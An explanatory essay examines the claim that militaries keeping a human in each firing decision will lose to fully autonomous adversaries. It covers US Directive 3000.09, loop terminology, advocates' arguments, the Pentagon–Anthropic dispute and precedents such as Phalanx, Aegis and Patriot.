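# The claim that forces with humans in the loop will lose to fully autonomous adversaries

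## What human control of a weapon means, and what US policy requires

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Navies and air-defense units have used such weapons in narrow roles for decades, and cheap drones with onboard computers have made much wider uses practical. Some US commanders, defense officials and members of congressional commissions now argue that a military that keeps a person involved in each decision to fire will lose to one that does not. They point to drone swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with one another, and to hypersonic missiles, which can maneuver while flying at more than five times the speed of sound. They also expect China to fight with full autonomy. Their argument depends on four premises: that these threats leave too little time for a human decision, that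 a force fights better without that decision, that China will remove human judgment from its own weapons, and that the right response to such an opponent is to become equally autonomous.

The two sides of the dispute don't always mean the same thing by a "human in the loop". They also appeal to a Pentagon policy that press accounts have described in contradictory ways.

### One engagement, step by step

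Suppose a missile is flying toward a warship. A radar picks up a reflection that stands out from the sea clutter (detection). Further reflections let a computer estimate the object's position, speed and course (tracking). The crew or the computer then works out what the object is from how it flies, what signals it gives off and whether it answers a coded friend-or-foe query (identification). If it is hostile, a person or a machine must decide to engage it, rank it against any other targets and choose the weapon (target assignment). The weapon fires, and an interceptor may steer itself over the last stretch. Sensors check whether the target is gone (damage assessment), and if it is not, the sequence resumes at target assignment.

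Machines already do most of the detecting and tracking. The dispute is about the span from identification to firing, where a person can have one of three roles:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires.
- With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system selects and engages targets and no person is able to intervene in time.

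If the person does nothing, an in-the-loop weapon does not fire, but an on-the-loop weapon does. The line between on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons depends on the time available as much as on the design, since a supervisor with only one second to press a stop button is effectively out of the loop. Even when a weapon is out of the loop, people have made decisions before the attack. For example, a commander may have given pre-authorization, which lets a system fire at targets that meet set criteria in a set place and time.

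In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) argues for abandoning the terms "in," "on" and "out of the loop." He traces the vocabulary to a 1965 study for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. That division worked for simple machines, but DiNapoli objects that whether a human is in the loop now depends on where one draws the loop. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping a set distance from the car in front, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. The Air Force's planned drone wingmen raise the same difficulty, because a pilot in a crewed aircraft will give orders that the drones carry out. Some would put that pilot on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a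 human who only gives the initial order as out of it. DiNapoli also objects that the categories set no threshold for the quality of the human's involvement, so a person who approves without understanding still counts as in the loop. Both objections are sound, but the three terms remain usable if the speaker names the decision they apply to. Here, that decision is the single engagement.

### The OODA loop

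Military writers also use "loop" in a second sense. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, described combat as a contest between two decision cycles, now called OODA loops. Each side observes, orients itself (fits what it has seen into its understanding of the situation), decides and acts, and the action changes what both sides observe next. On the usual reading, the side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists, though critics dispute how central speed is to Boyd's idea. Advocates of autonomy combine the two senses of "loop" when they argue that a person who must approve each shot adds time to the "decide" step, so an adversary without such a person finishes the cycle first. Boyd's model doesn't establish how much time approval adds or whether the delay changes the outcome, so both need separate evidence.

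### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and reissued on January 25, 2023. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, led the working group that drafted the original. The think tank called the revision the first major update in the policy's history when it introduced his commentary on the new text, Scharre (2023). The central rule of the reissued directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

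The glossary doesn't define "appropriate", so its meaning has to be inferred from the requirements around it. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Testers must try it under realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Trained operators must be able to see its status and switch its functions on and off. The department asks for unintended engagements to be reduced to "acceptable levels", and says this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing.

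The policy does not specify when the judgment must take place. Senior officials who review a design check that it allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", and planning can end hours before a shot. A commander who decides where, when and against what to release a weapon may therefore have exercised appropriate judgment without seeing the target it hits.

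The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

| Category in the directive | What the operator does | Nearest loop category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual target or specific target group | In the loop | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | On the loop | Required, outside the exempt uses |
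| Autonomous, without that supervision | Activates the weapon | Out of the loop | Required, unless the weapon applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects |

The first row matches the loop categories only loosely, because a semi-autonomous weapon may track, identify and prioritize targets, and even choose when to fire, as long as an operator has selected the targets. The operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank doesn't qualify as a specific group, so an operator who sends munitions to find any tank of that model has left the selection to the machine.

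In senior review, three officials must all approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. If an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environment or targets change substantially, the process starts over. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

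Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and three uses of autonomous weapons escape it as well:

- An operator-supervised system may defend an installation or a crewed platform against time-critical or saturation attacks, the latter being attacks with more incoming weapons than the defender can handle one by one. It may select only materiel, meaning objects and not people. Ship guns such as Phalanx and missile batteries such as Patriot do this kind of work.
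- An operator-supervised system may defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again against materiel only.
- An autonomous system may apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel.

The case that advocates of autonomy cite most is a mass of missiles or drones arriving too fast for a person to approve each shot, and the department has already exempted weapons that defend against such attacks from its highest level of review. The exemption covers only that review, so these weapons must still meet the judgment standard, and a commander needs specific approval to use one outside the exempt roles.

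It is hard to know how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through it. It also reported that a Pentagon official, asked in January 2023 whether any had, would not comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still sharing little information three years later.

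### Does US policy require a human in the loop?

A 2021 press report described a human role in lethal decisions as official policy, while a 2024 report held that policy had never required a human in the loop. The text of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons supports the 2024 report. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without further intervention and lays out how to get one approved, so it cannot also require a person to approve every engagement. This position predates the 2023 version. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) was in force in 2021 with only administrative changes, and when the new version came out, Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, wrote for the Pentagon that the directive's core "remains unchanged".

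The 2021 account did have some basis. DiNapoli quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, who told reporters that year that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Pelini was discussing defense against small drones, and the Pentagon's own release attributed the restriction to rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. Commanders can tighten or loosen those rules without changing the directive. By February 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, doubted that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. For nuclear weapons, however, a 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

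### Whether the directive has changed since 2023

The directive was not revised in 2025; DefenseScoop reported in June 2026 that the latest revision was from 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to issue an update, so one is now due or overdue. It also requires the department to review the directive every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that month to ask what the Pentagon would do to limit the risk if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

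The 90 days ran out around September 3, and it is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline. No report of a new text has surfaced, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the policy, though a successor may exist.

According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. Its new chapter on the future describes present practice as human in the loop and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and does not authorize any weapon. When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon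 official said a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" but did not specify which decisions are critical.

### Software that assigns targets

The three categories fit a single weapon with a single operator reasonably well, but they fit much less well when software directs many weapons together. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, calls this software the orchestration layer. It merges sensor feeds into one picture, keeps drones out of each other's way and assigns tasks. Ukraine's Delta system already does much of this. The need for manpower creates pressure to automate further, since a typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. Bondar and Mande expect that such software will soon select and engage targets with no operator in the loop.

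A program might match each of a hundred drones to a target. If a pilot confirms every strike, a human is in the loop for each strike, but the program has chosen what the pilot looks at. If a commander approves the whole plan at once and watches it run, the commander is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for each strike. If the program then reassigns a drone in mid-flight, faster than anyone can follow, nobody is in or on the loop for that engagement. DiNapoli cites a similar exercise by Joseph Chapa, a defense official, who argued that one imaginary swarm could fall into any of the three categories.

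Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether inside a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The present definition is close to this because it is based on what a system does, not what it is made of. But the directive leaves a gap by excluding autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" and relying on a Pentagon dictionary to define "weapon system". If officials class assignment software as a command tool, and every drone under it as semi-autonomous, the two together could select targets for a whole force without anyone submitting the combination for senior review.

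Bondar and Mande's proposal may be too broad. It would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include an analysis tool that only flags a vehicle as suspicious. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would rather update the definitions than rewrite them.

### The autonomous warfare command

Two announcements in April 2026 used nearly the same name. On April 21 General Francis Donovan set up an Autonomous Warfare Command within US Southern Command, the headquarters he leads, which is responsible for Latin America and the Caribbean (Air University, *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). CSIS's *Autonomy and Affordable Mass in Latin America and the Caribbean* describes its job as fielding autonomous, semi-autonomous and uncrewed systems against drug cartels and in natural disasters. Eight days later Hegseth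 told a House committee that the Pentagon would "shortly announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare", meaning a joint organization subordinate to one of the main combatant commands. When DefenseScoop asked whether he meant Donovan's unit, the Pentagon referred it back to his testimony (*Hegseth*, 2026).

On September 30, Hegseth went further and proposed a full Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A team named Project Agincourt is to build it. According to the team's schedule, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027.

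Accounts differ on whether Congress must first authorize a new combatant command by statute. Vincent writes that it must. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces quickly and to win "the cost exchange". It doesn't specify who approves an engagement, which Directive 3000.09 and the rules of engagement still govern.

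## The case that forces with humans in the loop will lose

On December 2, 2023, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, told the Reagan National Defense Forum, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He called time the critical parameter on the battlefield. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he expected AI to do much more complicated things than people can, more accurately and much faster. He said people could still watch over the AI, but "if you try to intervene you are going to lose."

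A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, uses Boyd's OODA loop to argue that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing but cannot speed up the human decision, so an opponent that automates the whole cycle is orders of magnitude faster. The piece limits this argument to certain decisions and develops it mainly for computer security. The Zero Day Clock tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that exploits it. It fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, so a defender who waits for a person to review each repair may be too late. The piece is more cautious about lethal weapons, because nobody has yet gathered the evidence to justify trusting most autonomous systems.

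Heins, then an Air Force major at the Naval War College, compared autonomy with the machine gun in *Letting Go of the Loop* (2018). In 1893 about 300 colonial police with five machine guns beat off thousands of Matabele fighters in what is now Zimbabwe. European commanders were still slow to give up their older ideas of war, and learned how much the machine gun had changed it only in the First World War. Heins thought the United States would learn a similar lesson if it held back from autonomous weapons. The comparison supports adopting new weapons early, but it doesn't bear on who should decide to fire, because a person fired each of those machine guns.

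### The four premises

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Time premise: drone swarms and hypersonic missiles leave too little time for a human decision on each engagement.
2. Performance premise: a force fights better with that human decision removed.
3. Adversary premise: China will remove human judgment from its own weapons.
4. Matching premise: the right answer to an autonomous opponent is to become equally autonomous.

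Proponents conclude that a force that keeps a person in each decision will lose to one that doesn't, so the United States must remove people from those decisions.

To support the time premise, advocates cite the number of attacking weapons as much as their speed. In January 2018 rebels in Syria sent thirteen drones carrying explosives against two Russian bases. The Russians stopped the attack, though three drones exploded when they hit the ground. Heins calculated that if the rebels had sent 1,300 drones and the Russians had done equally well, 300 would have exploded, and he expected the defenders to do worse. He estimated that a thousand drones would cost around $1.5 million. His example shows how large numbers can defeat a defense, but the defenders might run out of ammunition before they ran out of time to decide.

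The performance premise needs separate support, because a machine that decides quickly may decide badly. Heins expected computers to process more information than people, faster and more accurately. The Cipher Brief piece adds that a person who checks a list of targets that AI has drawn from thousands of sensor readings can't redo the analysis at the speed of the operation. The reviewer can catch glaring errors, but under pressure tends to approve whatever is on the list. The force then accepts the delay and gets little of the safety that was supposed to justify it. One remedy the piece offers is to slow the system or narrow its task until a person can properly review its output. The other is to admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls accordingly. Only the second remedy removes the human, so weak review doesn't by itself establish the performance premise.

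Advocates usually present the premise that adversaries will take humans out of the loop as an expectation. Kendall told *The New York Times* in 2023, according to 311 Institute's *The Pentagon gets closer to fully autonomous war with new edict*, that he didn't think potential US opponents would limit themselves, and that this would give them "a huge advantage". Heins thought the weaker side would find the gain in speed too tempting to refuse. Neither man was describing Chinese orders or doctrine. The piece in The Cipher Brief says only that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling".

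Heins wrote that if an adversary automated killing, the United States "would have no choice but to similarly implement automation" or risk losing the engagement. A primer that the Connecticut Debate Association circulated in February 2025 reports that some senior military and defense leaders have said the country "may be compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

The premises don't all bear on every use of autonomy. A hypersonic missile leaves a defender just as little time if a Chinese officer ordered the launch as it would if a computer had. The case for automated missile defense therefore needs the time premise and a defensive system that works, and it survives even if China keeps a person in every decision. The case for removing people from attacks does depend on what the opponent does and on whether machines choose targets well. It helps to separate three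 claims that people make in the same words:

- The defensive claim is that people cannot approve each shot against a mass of incoming weapons.
- The offensive claim is that human approval slows a force's own attacks enough to lose it the fight.
- The general claim is that any force with humans in or on the loop will lose.

### The defensive claim

General John Murray led Army Futures Command, the Army's modernization headquarters, when he spoke at a 2021 West Point conference on the law of war. He asked his audience to picture a hundred or more drones flying in low and jamming American sensors so that nobody could detect them until the last moment. He asked whether a person could work out which ones to engage first and then make 100 separate decisions. He then asked whether a human in the loop was "even necessary", but limited the question to "effects against an unmanned platform". According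 to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*, he added that the military already worked this way in some cases, such as with C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over bases, and the automated mode of the Patriot missile.

Murray said a human has to be part of any decision that would have a lethal effect on another human being. He expected time pressure to reach commanders too, and warned that they would seldom be able to gather around a map with a military lawyer before a strike, as he had done throughout his career. But he presented this as a problem for the Army to solve and didn't propose removing the commander.

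He also described an exercise that counts against the stronger claims. At the Army's Project Convergence in the fall of 2020, software found possible targets in satellite images and passed them to artillery batteries in tens of seconds, a process that usually takes tens of minutes. A person still approved every order before it went to the guns, which suggests that much of the usual delay comes from handling information rather than from the decision itself. The exercise doesn't show whether tens of seconds would be fast enough against a swarm.

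*Wired* ran a shortened version of Murray's question the next month, without the words about unmanned targets, and The Lowdown Blog (2021) reposted it. The article introduced his remarks as a challenge to the idea that a person should make every decision about lethal force, then quoted him asking whether a human in the loop was necessary. Someone who read only that passage would think Murray doubted the need for human control over killing people, although he had said he would keep that control.

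The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence raised a similar worry about defense in its final report in March 2021, a month before Murray spoke. Congress had created the commission in the 2019 defense authorization act. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The commission argued that even the best human operator could not defend against many machines making thousands of maneuvers a second, and concluded that human defenders would need AI to help them. It supported autonomous weapons on the condition that a human commander or operator authorized them, and it warned that such weapons could escalate a crisis.

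The commission's 2019 interim report is a better source for the adversary and matching premises. The commissioners wrote that, because of the choices competitors were making, the United States must examine AI for military use, "including concepts for AI-enabled autonomous operations". They feared that argument over ethics would "paralyze AI development". Breaking Defense's headline, *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons*, went further. The commissioners had called for a study of concepts, "autonomous operations" covers much more than weapons, and they stressed that the report contained no final recommendations. But they never used the phrase "human in the loop", which the Pentagon favored at the time, so Breaking Defense had some reason to read the report as a change of emphasis.

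### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the most widely reported example of the defensive claim in March 2026. On the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), he discussed Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield that would put some of its weapons in orbit. He described a Chinese hypersonic missile that climbs for 90 seconds, then separates and releases decoys. The defender then can't tell which object carries the warhead, so the aim is to hit the missile from space before it separates. Michael said a person couldn't react in time and might not be able to tell the objects apart by eye. He considered an automatic shot low risk because it would happen in space, against something that was attacking.

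The 90 seconds in this account are the time available for one kind of shot early in the missile's flight, not the whole time between launch and impact. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* shortened the example to the United States "having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile". Michael had encouraged this reading himself in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), where he spoke of a barrage arriving at hypersonic speed, with "90 seconds to act", though later in the interview he tied the figure to interceptors in orbit.

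His second example was a base at night, where an automated laser shoots down hundreds of drones descending on sleeping troops. Both examples involve defense against objects. When the hosts asked about weapons that could kill civilians, Michael said on All-In that "we're not even close to there yet" and that the Pentagon wouldn't consider such a system ready. He wanted the degree of autonomy to depend on how much harm a mistake could do. He reasoned that a laser that misses a drone does little harm, but a weapon used in a crowded city has to meet a much higher standard. He does expect AI to control drone swarms "to some degree or another" in future wars, but it is unclear how much of the claim he accepts for offensive weapons.

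### Anthropic's objection about reliability

Michael's examples came out of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had supplied its Claude AI models to the Pentagon's classified networks under terms that restricted their use. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use instead. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 26, 2026) that frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that trained troops show every day.

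Amodei was objecting to the performance premise as it applies to present models. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable but the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection also concerns general-purpose models such as Claude, so it has little bearing on the narrow software in a Phalanx gun, which has a far smaller task.

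In his first public response, Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). A week later, he said on All-In that he had raised the hypersonic missile and drone swarm scenarios with Anthropic during the negotiations and that the company had offered an exception for each. He found this unworkable because he couldn't predict every military use of AI over the next 20 years. He also made a version of the matching argument, that China would steal American models, strip out their safeguards and use them against a US military whose own models were still restricted.

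If Michael's account is accurate, the two sides had largely agreed on the cases he uses to show why autonomy is necessary, but disagreed about who would decide the next case. Anthropic disputes parts of the account. According to a Semafor report that Pirate Wires cites, Anthropic said his story that he would have to phone the company for each further exception was "patently false." Michael said 20 people in the room could confirm it.

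Michael and Amodei were closer on reliability than their quarrel suggested. One of the podcast's hosts compared military AI to self-driving cars and asked when it would make far fewer mistakes than people. Michael said he didn't know, that "it's certainly not there", and that nobody would want to take huge risks with it yet. He offered no test results to answer Amodei's objection, and he had more or less conceded the objection for weapons that might kill civilians.

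The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut off its defense work, and the company said it would sue. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, SecurityWeek reported, citing Michael. Kendall had gone further than Michael in publicly supporting autonomous weapons but still regarded the designation as an abuse of power, according to the summary of ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*.

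### The offensive claim

Kendall's views on attack go back at least to August 2016, when he was the Pentagon's top weapons buyer. He told an Army conference about an Israeli experiment with a tank that detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed the gun, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. Automating the shot "would take nothing", he said. In Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?*, he predicted that others would automate it because they would be less constrained, which would put the United States at "a fundamental disadvantage".

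In 2016 he worried that American forces' care to avoid killing civilians slowed their decisions, and that an opponent less concerned about civilians could decide more quickly. By 2023 he was talking about the time a person needs to think and act. Removing the operator would eliminate this second delay but only part of the first, because a machine that followed American rules on civilians would still have to hold its fire when it could not identify who was in the way. An opponent without such rules would keep some of its advantage even against a fully autonomous American force.

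Kendall was also less certain in 2016. Work, then deputy secretary of defense, believed that people and machines together would make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall conceded that Work might be right for now but wondered for how long. Three Army leaders objected politely after he spoke. One of them, General David Perkins, pointed out that nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight either, so commanders decide beforehand where and when to fire. He thought the Army should put far more autonomous weapons through the same process. A Pentagon spokesman then wrote that Kendall had never suggested changing the department's policies or values.

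His 2023 remarks were firmer. In the *New York Times* interview, according to 311 Institute, he said that AI drones would need to be able to make lethal decisions under human supervision, and that allowing or forbidding such individual decisions was "the difference between winning and losing". At the Reagan forum he again allowed supervision. He was rejecting a human in the loop but accepting a human on the loop. But he expected the side whose supervisor stepped in to lose. That would leave the supervisor little to do except watch, which brings his position close to the general claim.

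When Kendall said "If the human is in the loop, you will lose", he was describing what AI "will be able to do", and he spent part of the same session on the law. He said that governments enforce laws against people, not machines, so the task was to work out whom to hold responsible for an AI's actions and what institutions must do before they field it. He was moving human responsibility to an earlier stage, much as Directive 3000.09 permits. He also did not speak for the whole service. General David Allvin, the Air Force chief of staff, told another session of the forum that the future was "about human-machine teaming", with algorithms preparing the information and people making the decision.

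In 2026, after leaving office, Kendall told a roundtable at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, that once AI is better than a person at "deciding who to kill", the military should "let the AI do it". He added, "But you got to be confident of that." Air Force Times' *'Let the AI do it'* reports that he wanted testing to confirm that a system does exactly what its designers intended, and wanted it to start out better than a person at his or her best. He also suggested running human supervisors through intensive simulations to see whether their interventions were necessary.

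Under this condition, the performance premise has to be established for each weapon, not just predicted. Kendall's own evidence doesn't yet meet the condition. He described flying in an F-16 controlled by an AI that he found as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. When the jet reached the minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, the AI brought it back up and resumed the maneuver. The flying was impressive, but it involved no judgment about whom to kill. His other example was a rifle range with pop-up targets, where he found it "easy to imagine" a perfect AI, but on a range someone has already decided what counts as a target.

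He hasn't given up the larger prediction. His 2026 book is titled *Lethal Autonomy: The Future of Warfare Whether We Like It or Not*, and in CSIS's *Are Soldiers Obsolete?* he discussed the book as a guide to a possible conflict with China.

Heins also made the claim about offensive weapons, and he proposed introducing autonomy in stages. He would begin with defensive systems, which politicians would accept more readily, and use them to develop the technology for offensive weapons in case the country came to need them. Commanders would treat these weapons somewhat as they treat subordinates under mission command, in which they set an aim and let the subordinate choose the method. He wanted people out of the decision "at least for portions of a system's mission", a narrower demand than removing them from the whole force.

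### The general claim

James Lacey makes the general claim without Kendall's allowance for supervision in *Humanity's Last Order*, an essay published in Small Wars Journal on August 24, 2026. Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College who was giving his own opinion, writes that any military that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, "will lose". He rejects a proposal from the AI company Scale that people stay on the loop, set limits in advance and intervene when necessary, even if this slows the fighting. Lacey argues that against an equally advanced enemy, the side that slows down for a human will have its forces shattered.

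Lacey imagines millions of drones in thousands of swarms, with software agents in command at every level. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 on the first, an agent traveling with the swarm redistributes the remaining 9,000. If the enemy destroys the whole swarm, a higher agent sends drones from elsewhere, and an agent above that may give up the operation and look for a better opening in another region. Each agent acts within a "commander's intent" that staff officers wrote before the war, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long. This document is the last order in his title. It would also have to contain every moral limit on the fighting, because the system would have none of its own.

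Lacey's claim is more limited than his opening sentence suggests. Complete control by AI applies "at least in the most crucial and decisive early engagements", and he expects ordinary forces to matter afterward, partly because AI may fail when it meets something outside its training. The claim also depends on artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people. He later writes that a delay of decades would make little difference because the US military has enough training data to build an equivalent for war alone, but that is also a forecast. He cites no test or battle in which a force lost because a human supervisor stepped in, and he asks readers to judge his scenario by whether it is plausible. But a plausible scenario can show only that such a force might lose, which is a weaker conclusion than his.

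Throughout, he argues that humans must keep one decision, whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. But he also argues that weapons must be ready to defend themselves without authorization if the enemy strikes first. He doesn't explain who or what would determine that the enemy had struck, even though false alarms are mistakes about whether the enemy has attacked.

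## The reply that automated defense is already accepted

Critics can accept that no crew could approve a hundred shots in a minute and still reject the conclusion that forces with humans in the loop will lose. Militaries have let machines fire at incoming weapons for more than 40 years, and Directive 3000.09 exempts the main uses from senior review. If the advocates' best examples are of defenses the United States already automates, those examples give it no reason to change how it attacks.

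### What the crew sets and what the machine decides

Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defenses. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the gun automatically searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires, assesses whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire. The crew chooses beforehand whether the gun runs this whole sequence in automatic mode or waits for an operator to fire in manual mode. An operator can override the gun and break off an engagement, so in automatic mode the crew is on the loop if there is time to react. The Navy tested Phalanx at sea in 1977 and first installed it on a ship in 1980.

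C-RAM puts the same gun on land. Friendly helicopters and transport planes often share the sky over a base, so the crew also has to keep the gun from firing at them. General Murray cited C-RAM as a system that already works automatically, but it is unclear how often crews in the field let it fire without approving the shot.

The first Aegis ship entered service in 1983. Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and it covers a far larger area than Phalanx. The crew pre-authorizes actions by writing rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each rule describes a kind of track, for instance by its speed, altitude and distance from the ship, and the crew decides how much the system may do when a track matches. At the highest setting, the system fires unless someone stops it, and the crew has a switch that blocks firing.

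The Army fielded Patriot, its main air and missile defense system, in January 1984. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes how people control it. They program the criteria the computer uses to classify a track, choose the mode, and set the launchers to standby or ready. In semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only after an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. But Hawley found that automatic mode gave people few points at which to influence the computer's choices.

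Engineers had taken the logic of that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system meant to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is much more likely. Hawley judged its algorithms too "brittle" for this, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles, a process too fast and complex for a person to take part in directly.

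Safeguard's history suggests that automated defense is safer in some places than in others. Emil Michael's example of an interceptor in orbit resembles Safeguard, since few friendly objects would be in the way. His example of a laser over a base at night is closer to Patriot, because friendly aircraft may share the airspace.

### How many militaries have them

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (March 2026), that the US military and "basically 40 militaries around the world" have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. His main example was Phalanx, where he said an operator can switch on the algorithm to pick and hit incoming missiles if there are too many.

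The starting date fits, since Phalanx went to sea in 1980. The number is harder to check because Horowitz gave no list. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS* lists 24 allied nations that use Phalanx, which makes 25 countries with the United States. Others have Patriot, or European, Russian or Chinese guns that do a similar job, so a total of around 40 is plausible, and the reply would be nearly as strong with 25. The total must include countries that acquired such weapons after the early 1980s. Owning a weapon with an automatic mode also doesn't mean using that mode.

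### What the precedent supports

The inference runs as follows:

1. The standard examples, a missile in flight and drones over a base, are defensive shots at unmanned objects that are already attacking.
2. US policy permits machines to take such shots, and the Navy has had a weapon that does so since 1980.
3. The examples therefore show that some defenses need automatic fire, but they don't show that present policy stands in the way.
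4. A weapon sent to find and kill people has a different task. It must tell fighters from civilians, and its own side usually chooses when to attack.
5. Anyone who wants the same freedom for offensive weapons must show separately that human approval costs more there than it is worth.

On this reply, the time premise holds for close-in defense but does not carry over to the claim about offensive weapons. There may be a separate case for autonomy in offensive weapons. Horowitz notes that jamming in Ukraine cuts the link between pilot and drone, so some drones now finish the last stretch alone. That argument depends on lost communications, so it does not support autonomy for drones with a working link.

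Michael's orbital interceptor might still need senior review, because it would defend a whole country and the directive's exemption covers installations and crewed platforms. The directive does not forbid the weapon, though, since the review can approve it. The word "unmanned" in the inference also needs care, because the current Phalanx can engage aircraft, helicopters and small fast boats, according to the U.S. Navy. The exemption covers materiel, and on its face a boat is materiel whether or not anyone is aboard. Militaries have therefore already accepted some automatic fire that could kill people inside a vehicle, but the exemption does not let a machine select people themselves as targets.

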